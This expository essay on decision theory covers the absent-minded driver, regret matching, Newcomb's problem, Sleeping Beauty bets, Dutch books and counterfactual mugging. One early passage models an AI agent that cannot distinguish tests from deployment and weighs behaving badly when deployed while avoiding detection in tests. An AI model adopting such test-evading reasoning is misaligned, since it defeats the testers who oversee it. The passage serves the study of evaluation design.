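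The 2026 paper also tries *regret matching*, which game theorists have used very successfully for two-player games such as poker. After each round, the program adds to each action's score the amount by which that action would have done better than the current policy, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive scores. A variant, RM+, resets negative scores to zero. If the driver starts at p = 1/2 and uses RM+, his next values of p are 1, 0.2, 0.656, 0.664 and 0.666.

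Tewolde and colleagues compared these methods on 61 problems of three kinds. Some were random. Others resembled Battleship played by someone who forgets every missed shot, as a medical system might have to delete the records of people found unsuitable as donors. The rest were about testing AI agents in simulation. For comparison, the researchers also ran Gurobi, a commercial program that stops only once it has shown that its answer is within a small tolerance of the best.

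| Method | Problems on which it finished (of 61) | Problems on which it found the best value of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
| Gradient steps | 44 | 27 |
| AMSGrad (adaptive gradient steps) | 60 | 37 |
| Regret matching | 51 | 43 |
| RM+ | 55 | 43 |

The researchers tried several settings for each gradient method (27 for AMSGrad) and reported the best, which gave these methods some advantage over regret matching, which has no settings to adjust. Gurobi finished only on small problems. On a testing problem with about 13,000 nodes in its tree, it took more than four minutes to reach a value that RM+ found in one second.

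In the problems that the paper reports in detail, the faster methods also found the best value whenever Gurobi finished. But three of the random problems suggest that inferior stable policies are more than a curiosity. Gurobi ran out of time on these, yet it still found policies worth 0.72, 1.00 and 0.69, while the best median results of the other methods were 0.68, 0.95 and 0.65. The researchers also constructed a problem in which gradient steps and regret matching both end at a stable policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

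One of the testing problems shows how such a policy can arise. An agent earns 10 if it behaves badly when deployed and 1 if it behaves well, but it can't tell deployment from a test. If it behaves badly in a test, it earns nothing. The tester runs at most two tests before deployment. The first has probability 4/5, and we assume that the tester decides on the second with the same probability. Always behaving badly is then worth 2 to the agent, and this policy is stable because behaving well on just one occasion would lower the agent's expected payoff. If that occasion was the first test, which has probability 4/5, the agent would gain 2 on average. If it was deployment without any test, which has probability 1/5, the agent would lose 9. The expected gain of 1.6 is smaller than the expected loss of 1.8. However, a policy of behaving well with a probability of about 55% on every occasion would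 be worth more, about 2.4.

### Extending the method to Newcomb's problem

The driver's two visits are connected because the same person chooses at both. In other decision problems, the agent's choice is connected with someone else's prediction of it. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether the method still works in those problems.

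They start with Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Agents who take only the closed box nearly always leave with a million, so EDT recommends doing that, and it is also the policy with the highest ex ante value. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000 whatever they are.

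But a predictor might work by simulating the agent. If the simulated and real agents have the same experience, the agent can't tell which one it is, just as the driver can't tell X from Y. Cooper and colleagues credit this idea to several earlier writers, including Taylor (2016) and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). With a credence of 1/2 in each possibility, a causal agent reasons that taking one box gains $1,000,000 if it is in the simulation, because that causes the predictor to fill the box, and loses $1,000 if it is not. The expected gain is $499,500, so even CDT now recommends taking one box. The slope identity holds here too. If p is the probability of taking one box, the ex ante value rises by $999,000 as p goes from 0 to 1, and dividing that by the two occasions of choice gives $499,500.

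The method also covers a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random after heads, and simulates the agent after tails. The agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails, as in Sleeping Beauty, so its credence that it is in the simulation is 1/3 on the per-visit method and 1/4 on the per-trip method. A causal agent with the per-visit credence expects to gain about $332,667 by taking one box instead of two. Multiplying this by the average of 1.5 choices gives $499,000, which is exactly the difference between the ex ante values of taking one box ($750,000) and taking two ($251,000).

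Other connections between agents' choices require stranger simulations. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other, and Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if, for each decision, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Her two decisions would then involve six simulated Dorotheas in addition to the real one, so Dorothea's per-visit credence that she is the real one should be only 1/7.

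Exact models of this kind exist only when the connection is a polynomial of a suitable form. Cooper and colleagues show that a series of simulation models can approximate any continuous connection as closely as one likes, and that the models' best policies then approach those of the original problem. If the connection also has a well-defined slope everywhere, they can use simulations that match only how the other party responds to small changes in the agent's policy. They also give a rule called "Generalised Generalised Thirding" that assigns the credences directly, without a model of simulations. Under either of the last two methods, every policy with the highest ex ante value is stable for a causal agent, though other policies may be stable too, as with the driver.

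The mathematics is sound, but these credences are harder to regard as beliefs than the driver's 3/5. He can check 3/5 against a record of his visits. Theodora doesn't run any simulations, so Dorothea has no record in which six out of seven Dorotheas are simulated. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as the agent does, even if that thing is not a working copy of the agent. Someone who rejects that suggestion will see 1/7 as a number chosen to make CDT give the desired answer.

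The approach assumes that, once everyone's policies are fixed, their actions at different times are independent random draws, and Cooper and colleagues show that it needs this assumption. It also fails when the connection is discontinuous. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box only if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least 1/2. The best policy is to take one box with probability exactly 1/2, which is worth $1,000,500. With any lower probability, the agent loses the million. A finite number of simulated choices can't reproduce this, because the ex ante value would then be a polynomial in that probability, and polynomials are continuous. Cooper and colleagues show that for some problems with discontinuous connections, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief, combined with CDT, is always compatible with the best policy.

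## Pricing bets and scoring forecasts under a fixed policy

Suppose the driver has settled on p = 2/3 and will keep to it. A bookmaker in the back seat offers him a ticket that pays 1 if the intersection in front of them is X and nothing if it is Y. The driver only has to decide what the ticket is worth, because buying it doesn't affect how he drives and so doesn't change how often he reaches each intersection.

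### What a ticket on X is worth

If the bookmaker offers a ticket at every visit, the driver will either buy at both intersections or refuse at both, because they look the same to him. In 900 trips, always buying gets him 1,500 tickets, of which 900 pay. At a price of c, he makes 900 − 1,500c. If c is below 3/5, that is more than the 0 he gets by always refusing.

Suppose the bookmaker still asks at every visit but lets only one purchase per trip stand. If a trip had two visits, he picks one at random afterward and cancels any ticket from the other. A driver who always says yes keeps 900 tickets. On average, 600 of them were bought at X, as in the per-trip count, so he should buy at any price below 2/3.

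An updateless driver can work out both prices before he leaves the bar. He compares the policies "buy" and "refuse" just as he compared values of p, using the probabilities of the three possible trips and the terms of sale, so he doesn't need a credence about where he is. The two prices match the per-visit and per-trip credences, but he doesn't change his mind about where he is when the bookmaker changes the terms.

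The break-even price is still 3/5 if the bookmaker offers a ticket at just one visit in a hundred, chosen at random. The driver will then hardly ever buy two tickets on the same trip, so double purchases can't be the only reason the price is lower.

| When a purchase counts | Average tickets in 900 trips | Winning tickets | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every visit | 1,500 | 900 | 3/5 |
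| At one visit in a hundred, chosen at random | 15 | 9 | 3/5 |
| At one visit from each trip, chosen at random | 900 | 600 | 2/3 |
| At the last visit of each trip | 900 | 300 | 1/3 |

The price depends on whether some visits are more likely to count than others. If one visit from each trip counts, the only visit of a short trip always counts, while each visit of a longer trip counts half the time, which raises the share of tickets that are for X. The 1/3 in the last row is clearly not the driver's credence that he is at X, and the 2/3 above it is no better evidence of that credence.

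A driver with per-visit credences can also arrive at the price of 2/3 himself. He gives 1/5 to being at X on a trip that ends there, 2/5 to being at X on a longer trip, and 2/5 to being at Y. His purchase is certain to stand in the first case and has probability 1/2 of standing in each of the others. Multiplying each credence by the probability that the purchase stands gives three weights of 1/5. Two of the three are for X, so he will pay up to 2/3 even though he believes he is at X with probability 3/5.

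The terms of the bet matter just as much if the driver has a goal other than maximizing his expected winnings. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) argues that Beauty should follow the Kelly criterion, which sets stakes so that wealth grows as fast as possible, and that she will then bet as a thirder. At even odds, the Kelly stake is a fraction of one's money equal to twice one's credence minus 1. If the driver can bet on X at even odds at every visit, his money grows fastest when he stakes 1/5 of it each time, which corresponds to a credence of 3/5. If only one bet per trip counts, the best stake is 1/3, which corresponds to a credence of 2/3.

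### The forgetful passenger

In Aumann, Hart and Perry's example, a car reaches intersection X and then Y, continuing with probability 1/2 at each. A passenger can pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if the car goes past both exits. At the start, the ticket is worth only $25. At an intersection, she has a credence of 2/3 that she is at X, where the ticket wins with probability 1/4, and 1/3 that she is at Y, where it wins with probability 1/2. Her credence that it will win is therefore 1/3, so the ticket is worth $33⅓ to her and she expects to gain $3⅓ by buying it.

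She knows at the start that she will reach X and buy a ticket there, so why not buy one now? The answer in *The Forgetful Passenger* is that being at the start is like being certain that one is at X, where the ticket is a bad buy. It is a good buy only at Y, but she can't buy at Y without also buying at X. A count over 400 trips shows that this is worth doing:

| What the car does | Trips | Tickets bought at intersections | Cost | Prizes |
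|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits at X | 200 | 200 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Exits at Y | 100 | 200 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Passes both exits | 100 | 200 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | $18,000 | $20,000 |

She makes $2,000, or $5 per trip. The 400 tickets she buys at X lose $5 each on average, and the 200 she buys at Y gain $20 each. Since the start looks different from an intersection, an updateless passenger can have a separate instruction for each. She can see without any credence that buying only at intersections is best, since it is worth $5 per trip, while buying everywhere is worth $0 and buying only at the start is worth −$5.

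Aumann, Hart and Perry also show that this does not require absent-mindedness. In a second example, the passenger's probability of winning is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2 later. For instance, there could be three equally likely routes, where one losing route passes a red sign, the other passes a blue sign, and the winning route passes both, but the passenger forgets the first sign by the time she sees the second. At either sign, she can rule out one losing route, so a ticket that pays $100 if she wins is worth $50 to her there, compared with $33⅓ at the start. If she buys a ticket at every sign, $50 is also her break-even price, because the winning route includes two purchases and each losing route includes one, so on average half of her tickets win.

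### Scoring the driver's forecasts

Instead of selling tickets, the bookmaker could ask the driver at each intersection for the probability that it is X and charge him for his errors. Under squared error, the penalty for a forecast of r is (1 − r)² at X and r² at Y. For an ordinary event such as rain tomorrow, a forecaster minimizes his expected penalty only by reporting the probability he believes. Scores with this property are *strictly proper*.

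The bookmaker still has to choose whether to add the penalties from a trip with two visits or average them so that every trip counts equally. The table gives the total penalty for 900 trips if the driver makes the same forecast at every visit.

| Forecast that this is X | Adding over visits | Averaging within each trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 375 | 225 |
| 3/5 | 360 | 204 |
| 2/3 | 366.7 | 200 |
| 1 | 600 | 300 |

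The driver's best forecast is 3/5 if the bookmaker adds the penalties and 2/3 if the bookmaker averages them. Adding gives 900 penalties for visits to X and 600 for visits to Y, the same proportions as for an ordinary event with a probability of 3/5. Averaging gives X a weight of 600 and Y a weight of 300, as for an event with a probability of 2/3. These weights don't depend on squaring the error, so any strictly proper score leads to the same two forecasts. As with the tickets, an updateless driver can find them in advance by comparing policies of the form "report r".

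Kierland and Monton found this pattern for Sleeping Beauty in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* (2005), using squared error. Adding the errors favours the thirder's answer and averaging them favours the halfer's, as in the dispute between Schwarz and Ackermans. *Sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach* extends the result to all strictly proper scores, and reports that Kierland and Monton regard both methods as permissible, but for different goals.

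How accurate the driver's credence is depends on what is counted. A credence of 3/5 serves a passenger best if she acts on each forecast as she hears it, because every visit then matters to her. If an examiner instead gives the driver one grade per trip, based on his average error on that trip, a credence of 2/3 will get him better grades.

The driver can't choose a method separately for each question, because the resulting credences may be inconsistent with his policy. Suppose someone also asks him for the probability that this trip will end in the disastrous area. The best answer is 1/5 under adding and 1/3 under averaging. If he gives 3/5 for being at X, matching the share of visits, but 1/3 for ending in the disastrous area, matching the share of trips, his credences conflict with his chance of exiting. He can end up in the disastrous area only by exiting at X, so these credences imply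 that, if he is at X, he will exit with probability 5/9. But he exits only if a fair die lands on 1 or 2, which has probability 1/3.

*Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* argues that halfing fails even by the standard of average accuracy, because it is "average accuracy dominated" and thirding is not. Ordinarily, one option dominates another if it does better whatever happens. Neither of the driver's two forecasts dominates the other in this sense. On trips that end at the first exit, 2/3 has the lower average penalty (0.11 against 0.16), and on the others 3/5 does (0.26 against 0.28). An argument from dominance therefore has to compare more than fixed forecasts like these.

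### A money pump against per-trip credence

Several writers have tried to settle which credence is right by showing that people with the wrong one would lose money. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a problem with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. Chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. He reaches a decision point once if he goes left and, under his policy, twice if he goes right. He can't tell the visits apart. With per-trip credence, he gives 1/2 to having gone left and 1/4 to each visit on the right.

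At every visit, someone offers him a bet that wins him $1.10 if he went left and loses him $1 if he went right. He expects to gain 5 cents, so he accepts. But if he went right, he accepts twice, so he has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2, for an average loss of 45 cents. Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of 'money pump'", though he still wins whenever he goes left, so the loss is not certain.

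The argument depends on his getting the offer at every visit and judging each agreement separately. If only one agreement per trip counted, chosen at random, he really would gain 5 cents on average. An evidential agent with the same credences would instead take his acceptance as a sign that he accepts at both visits on the right, calculate an expected loss of 45 cents, and refuse.

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, made this kind of loss certain by adding a bet before Beauty falls asleep. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 15 that pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 if the coin landed heads.

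| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's ticket | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's ticket | asleep | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A causal halfer considers every ticket fair, and she would want them all at a slightly better price. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. Milano and Perea's Dutch strategy against the per-trip driver is another example.

Hitchcock also explains that such an argument is unfair if the bookmaker has to know more than the bettor. Suppose he sells Beauty, a thirder, a ticket for 15 on Sunday that pays 30 on heads, and another for 20 on Monday that pays 30 on tails. She loses 5 either way, but only if he does not offer the second ticket again on Tuesday. To avoid offering it again, he has to know what day it is, which she does not know. If she knew that he sold it only on Mondays, she would learn the day from the offer, her credence in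 tails would drop to 1/2, and she would refuse. In Hitchcock's own argument, the bookmaker can sleep and forget on the same schedule as Beauty, so he never needs to know more than she does.

### Which credence suits which decision theory

An evidential halfer is safe from Hitchcock's bets. When she wakes, she reasons that buying gains her 10 if the coin landed heads but loses her 20 if it landed tails, because she would buy on both days. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfing, accepts that Hitchcock's argument works against causal halfers but argues that CDT is unsuitable for this problem.

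Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty and in variants where she always wakes with the same information. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains why the two positions agree. Suppose Beauty wakes N times in a possible world that has probability P before the experiment, and that a bet offered at each waking would bring her a net amount of B there. Both agents accept the bet if

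the sum, over all possible worlds, of P × N × B is greater than 0.

The causal thirder gets N from her credences, since she gives more weight to worlds in which she wakes more often. The evidential halfer gets it from the payoff, since she assumes that she makes the same bet at every waking. An updateless agent uses the same sum because it is also the ex ante value of the policy "accept", and she doesn't need to decide whether N belongs to the credences or the payoff.

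A causal halfer leaves N out, while an evidential thirder counts it twice. Conitzer notes that Briggs gives a Dutch book against the evidential thirder as well. For example, a bookie can offer her a bet on Sunday that pays her 15 on heads and costs her 15 on tails, then a bet at each waking that costs her 20 on heads and pays her 5 on tails. She loses 5 either way. At each waking, she values the second bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so slightly better terms are enough to make her accept it.

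The same four combinations give the driver different prices for his ticket on X:

| How he chooses | Highest price if every purchase counts | Highest price if one per trip counts |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, per-visit credence | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| CDT, per-trip credence | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| EDT, per-visit credence | 5/9 | 3/5 |
| EDT, per-trip credence | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| UDT | 3/5 | 2/3 |

A bookmaker can't tell what the driver believes from a price of 2/3 without knowing both the terms of the bet and how the driver makes decisions. If every purchase counts, the causal driver with per-trip credence pays too much. At 0.65 a ticket, he would lose about 0.08 per trip. The evidential driver with per-visit credence refuses profitable tickets priced between 5/9 and 3/5.

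### Conitzer's sure loss for evidential bettors

Briggs's proof applies only if Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. Conitzer drops this condition and constructs a Dutch book that works against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders. In this version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. A fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin, with sides marked "grey" and "opposite", decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour (black if Monday's was white, white if it was black). When Beauty wakes, she sees the room's colour but doesn't know the day.

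The bookmaker makes two kinds of offer:

- Before the experiment, he sells a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands on "grey".
- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

If she always buys, she loses 2 overall either way. After "grey", she gains 22 on the early ticket and loses 24 on the one later ticket. After "opposite", she loses 20 on the early ticket and gains 9 on each of the two later ones.

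Everyone should buy the early ticket, which is worth 21. Suppose the agent then wakes in a white room. Three of the four possible sequences of rooms include a white one, each exactly once, so halfers and thirders agree that "opposite" has a probability of 2/3. A causal agent values the ticket offered in the room at 22 and refuses to pay 24. An evidential agent sees that a black room would not differ in any important way, so she takes buying here as strong evidence that she would buy there too. She would then gain 18 over the two days if the outcome is "opposite" and lose 24 if it is "grey". She expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys. She reasons the same way in a black room.

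Her mistake is counting her gains in black rooms but not all her losses there. The later ticket loses money in a black room only when the sequence is black and then grey, and she has ruled out that sequence because she is in a white room. An updateless agent compares policies without ruling anything out. Buying in rooms of one colour only is worth −1.5 and buying in both −3, so she refuses the later tickets and keeps the expected gain of 1 from the early one.

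The Dutch book depends on the assumption that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one. An evidential agent could avoid the book by denying this, but Conitzer finds the denial unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. We can add to the story a brain examination that has shown Beauty that the room's colour does not influence her decisions. The book still works if she is only 99% confident that she would choose alike in both rooms.

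Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss, in which two psychological twins bet from a joint account and can't communicate. He considers the argument a serious blow to EDT, but grants that it does not seem to apply where a choice is evidence about something in the environment, such as a brain lesion. The argument also does not apply to the original driver, because X and Y look the same to him. Briggs's proof still covers the driver if he is an evidential agent with per-trip credence.

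### How far payouts can test a credence

Conitzer's companion paper, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), asks when we can judge a credence by how much money an agent makes by betting on it. He calls a game *additive* if the agent's acts never affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and if each act adds its own amount to the total payout regardless of her other acts. In every additive game, a causal thirder gets the highest possible ex ante payout. She therefore can't fall for a Dutch book in such a game, because refusing every bet would leave her better off than the book's sure loss.

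A causal halfer can do worse. Suppose Beauty gets 3 for choosing "left" at a waking after heads and 2 for choosing "right" at a waking after tails. At each waking, the halfer expects 1.5 from "left" and 1 from "right", so she always chooses "left". Before the experiment, the expected value of that policy is 1.5, while the expected value of always choosing "right" is 2 because she wakes twice after tails.

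Unlike the driver's tickets, his driving decisions are not additive, because exiting at X removes the visit to Y. Conitzer shows that in games that are not additive, an agent with a mistaken belief can make more money than one with a correct belief. Beauty wakes on three days and presses "left" or "right" each time, without remembering the other days. She receives $200 if she never presses "right", $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is a causal agent who is sure that she presses the same button on both of the other days. Whichever button that is, pressing "right" today earns her $100 more than pressing "left". So she presses "right" every day and gets $100, although she would have got $200 by always pressing "left".

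Conitzer then adds a biased coin, so that Beauty plays this game with probability 99% and, with probability 1%, another that pays $100 each time she presses "left". If she has the correct credences, she still presses "right". If her credences are reversed, she presses "left" and her expected payoff is $201 instead of $99, even though those credences are wrong. An updateless agent with the right probabilities also prefers always pressing "left" to always pressing "right", so the causal agent's loss comes from her decision rule rather than her credences.

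Schwarz raises a different doubt in a blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. He describes a betting game in which causal agents lose $5 on average and evidential agents gain $5. The causal agents do worse because the game pairs them with other causal agents. Given what her partner does, a causal agent who had chosen differently would have faced an expected loss of $15, so Schwarz concludes that losing money in this game doesn't show she is irrational. This defence is reasonable for someone who can't influence her partner, but it is weaker for the driver, because his partner is himself at the other intersection and he can choose for both in the bar.

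Conitzer suggests one way to make a bet depend on belief alone, which is to suppose that Beauty receives chocolate as soon as she chooses and cares only about the next few moments. What she does on other days then doesn't matter to her, and her choice should reflect her present credence. A driver like this would pay up to 3/5 of a chocolate bar for a ticket on X if he had per-visit credence, and up to 2/3 if he had per-trip credence. But he would not care about his total over a trip, so losing chocolate in the long run would no longer be an objection to paying the higher price. Conitzer concedes that under assumptions this strict, we may learn nothing from the bet that we could not learn by discussing the probabilities directly.

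## Responding to new evidence under a fixed policy

An agent can fix its policy in advance and still respond to evidence, because the policy gives an act for each possible observation. Suppose a UDT agent has seen the winning lottery numbers and can still buy the matching ticket for $1. It will buy the ticket, as it would if it had updated, because "buy if the numbers match" is part of the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an agent who chooses by policy can always imitate one who updates on its observations, but not always the reverse.

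### When the best policy matches ordinary updating

A man decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. He loses 1 unit of utility by carrying it and 4 by getting wet. It rains on 30 of 100 mornings. The radio forecasts rain on 24 of those 30 and on 14 of the 70 dry mornings. The table shows his total loss for each forecast and act.

| Forecast | Takes umbrella | Leaves it at home |
|---|---|---|
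| Rain (38 mornings, 24 of them wet) | 38 | 96 |
| Dry (62 mornings, 6 of them wet) | 62 | 24 |

The cost of a policy is the sum of one number from each row, so he can find the best policy by taking the lower number in each. That policy is to take the umbrella if the forecast is rain and leave it if the forecast is dry, for a total of 62. Someone who updates on the forecast makes the same choices. After a forecast of rain, his credence in rain is 24/38, so going without the umbrella has an expected cost of 96/38, or about 2.5, compared with 1 for taking it. These expected costs are the numbers in the first row divided by 38.

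The general proof follows the same steps. Let P(w) be the prior probability of a possible world w, o(w) the observation the agent makes in it, and f(o) the act that policy f gives for observation o. Suppose the payoff in each world depends only on the act taken on the observation made there. The ex ante value of f is then

V(f) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × U(w, f(o(w))).

Now group the worlds by observation. If P(o) is the total probability of the worlds in which the agent observes o, ordinary updating gives each of those worlds a credence of P(w)/P(o), written P(w | o). So

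V(f) = the sum, over all observations o, of P(o) × E(o),

where E(o) = the sum, over the worlds in which the agent observes o, of P(w | o) × U(w, f(o)).

E(o) is the expected payoff of the act f(o), given the credences updated on o. P(o) doesn't depend on the policy, and E(o) depends on it only through f(o), so changing the act for one observation leaves the other terms unchanged. The agent therefore maximises V(f) by maximising each E(o), which is what someone who updates on o and maximises expected payoff would do.

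This is close to a theorem that Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, credits to Savage, Good and Brown. If you will learn something before making a choice, then by your prior credences, you can expect the best results from updating in the ordinary way and choosing by the updated credences. Pettigrew's version assumes that you will learn exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive propositions that cover every case.

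The condition is stricter than necessary for an agent who acts several times. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, notes that if such an agent never forgets anything and no one predicts its choices, it can update at each step and work backwards from the last choice. If its total payoff is also a sum of amounts earned at each step, it can treat each observation as a separate problem. A forgetful agent can split the sum in the same way if its payoffs add across visits and its acts don't affect how often it chooses. It then groups visits instead of worlds, and the weights within each group are per-visit credences. This is why the driver could price his tickets on X with a credence of 3/5.

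AlephNeil describes two ways the method can fail. The agent may return to the same observation within one history, as in the driver's problem, or something in the world may respond to the agent's policy before the agent carries it out, as in counterfactual mugging.

### A sign at the intersection

The original driver makes only one observation, "intersection", and may act on it twice in a trip. He gets the payoff for reaching home only if he continues the first time and exits the second, so no single act is enough to get it.

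Now suppose there is a sign at each intersection. It is lit with probability 0.8 at X and 0.2 at Y, independently each time. The driver can see it, but he still forgets whether he has already passed an intersection. He has four deterministic policies:

| When lit | When dark | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| continue | exit | 2.72 |
| continue | continue | 1 |
| exit | continue | 0.32 |
| exit | exit | 0 |

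The driver's best policy is to follow the sign, exiting when it is dark and continuing when it is lit. In 100 trips, he finds the sign at X dark on 20 and exits into the disastrous area. On the other 80 he continues to Y. The sign there is dark on 64 of those trips, and he exits for home. It is lit on the remaining 16, and he ends up at the motel. His total payoff is 64 × 4 + 16 × 1 = 272. Rolling a die would not improve on this.

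The sum doesn't split by observation, so he has to choose his acts for the dark sign and the lit sign together. The best act when the sign is dark depends on what he does when it is lit. Continuing when it is dark gains him 0.32 if he exits when it is lit, but loses him 1.72 if he continues when it is lit.

Once he has done so, he can work out his credences by counting visits.

| Sign | Visits to X | Visits to Y | Per-visit credence in X | Continuing here | Exiting here |
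|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit | 80 | 16 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| Dark | 20 | 64 | 0.24 | 1.57 | 3.05 |

The last two columns give the result of the single-visit check, which confirms both acts by a clear margin, whereas without the sign the driver was indifferent.

Per-trip credence also confirms them. It gives X the same 0.24 when the sign is dark, because a driver who exits at the first dark sign never sees two dark signs on one trip. It gives X 0.9 when the sign is lit, because he sees two lit signs on 16 of his trips and each of those visits gets half the weight. So the driver has updated, in that he is now much more confident about where he is and acts differently depending on what he sees, but he is still following the policy he chose in the bar.

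Suppose the sign is lit with probability r at X and 1 − r at Y. Following it has an expected payoff of r(4r + 1 − r), or 3r² + r. This is more than the 4/3 the driver gets by ignoring the sign and rolling his die if r is above (√17 − 1)/6, or about 0.52. At r = 0.5 the sign carries no information, and following it has an expected payoff of 1.25, the same as tossing a coin.

If r is between 0.5 and about 0.61, the driver's best policy is to follow the sign only partly, continuing when it is lit and randomizing when it is dark. Even a sign that is barely better than chance is therefore worth using. With r = 0.52, for example, he should continue with probability 0.28 when the sign is dark, which gives an ex ante value of about 1.39.

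The sign can never make a UDT driver worse off, since he can still follow any policy he could have followed without it. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives the corresponding theorem for agents who update: judged in advance, an informed decision is never worth less than an uninformed one. But that theorem, like Pettigrew's, is about ordinary problems, and in some others an agent who updates would do better not to look.

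### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging came up earlier with small stakes. In the original version, from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), the predictor Omega asks you for $100 after a coin lands tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. Omega is honest, and you will never meet it again.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
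|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A UDT agent pays the $100. You can't maximize expected payoff separately for each observation, because the payoff after heads depends on what you would do if asked, and you are asked only after tails. An agent who updates on being asked ignores the heads payoff and sees a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing.

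The driver never faced this conflict, because his credence of 3/5 agreed with the best policy once he used it in the right calculation. Here the updated credence of 1 is correct, and the calculation that leads to refusal contains no double counting, but UDT doesn't use that credence to choose.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two changes that discussions of UDT often treat as one, choosing a whole decision rule and not conditioning on one's observations, and finds that an agent needs both. Comparing policies instead of acts is not enough, because an agent who already knows that the coin landed tails will value the rules "pay" and "refuse" at −$100 and $0.

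Whether CDT and EDT agents agree to pay depends on when they are asked. According to LessWrong's page on UDT, both refuse after hearing that the coin landed tails. An evidential agent agrees if it can commit before hearing the result and regards its choice as strongly correlated with Omega's prediction. So an evidential agent that expects the offer, but can't commit before it is asked, would pay to avoid hearing how the coin landed. A causal agent agrees only if it can commit before Omega scans it to make the prediction, because afterwards its choice can't affect the prediction.

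The same problem can arise without a supernatural predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob, who is good at working out how she thinks. She loses p² dollars, where p is Bob's final credence that the card is High. If the card is Low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always does that, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, she always loses 25 cents. When Alice draws a Low card, she is in the position of the person Omega asks for $100. She can save 25 cents now by showing it, but a policy of showing Low cards costs her more on average.

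### Whether it is rational to pay

The main objection is that once the coin has landed tails, nothing you do will bring you the $10,000. Dynamic consistency favours keeping to the plan. Here it conflicts with what the economist Spyros Galanis calls consequentialism, the principle that your current preferences should not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that didn't happen. Someone who refuses to pay keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency, while UDT does the opposite.

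The usual reply is that you should want to be someone who pays. A commenter under Nesov's post asks you to imagine that Omega instead tells you that the coin landed heads and you would have received $10,000, but it predicted you would refuse to pay. You would then wish you were someone who pays. Before the toss, the two visits are equally likely, so you should want to be that kind of person, which requires paying when asked. If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract that would fine you $1,000 for refusing, and Nesov asks whether you should need one.

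A critic can accept that it is useful to be the kind of person who pays Omega and still deny that paying is rational, just as it might be useful to take a pill that made one act irrationally on some occasion. The driver had a good answer to this kind of doubt, since acting on it would leave him worse off on his actual trips. But after tails, the person who refuses Omega ends up $100 richer than the person who pays.

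AlephNeil also discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem that lies between these two. A man is stranded in the desert, and a motorist who can read his intentions will take him to town only if he will pay on arrival. Suppose rescue is worth 10 and paying costs 1. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying, but a man who would refuse never reaches town and gets 0 instead of 9. The case for paying is stronger here than in the mugging because the man who would refuse is worse off in the life he actually leads.

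Some versions of the mugging support UDT less than they seem to. If Omega predicts by simulating you, even CDT can recommend paying, as it recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If your credence that you are the simulation is 1/2, and you care about the real person's money, you expect to gain $4,950 by paying. But you are then no longer certain that the coin landed tails, and that certainty made the mugging difficult. In a symmetric version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. People who pay are then sure to gain $9,900. But an evidential agent would also pay, since paying now is good evidence that it would have paid on the other result. The example therefore counts against CDT more than it supports UDT.

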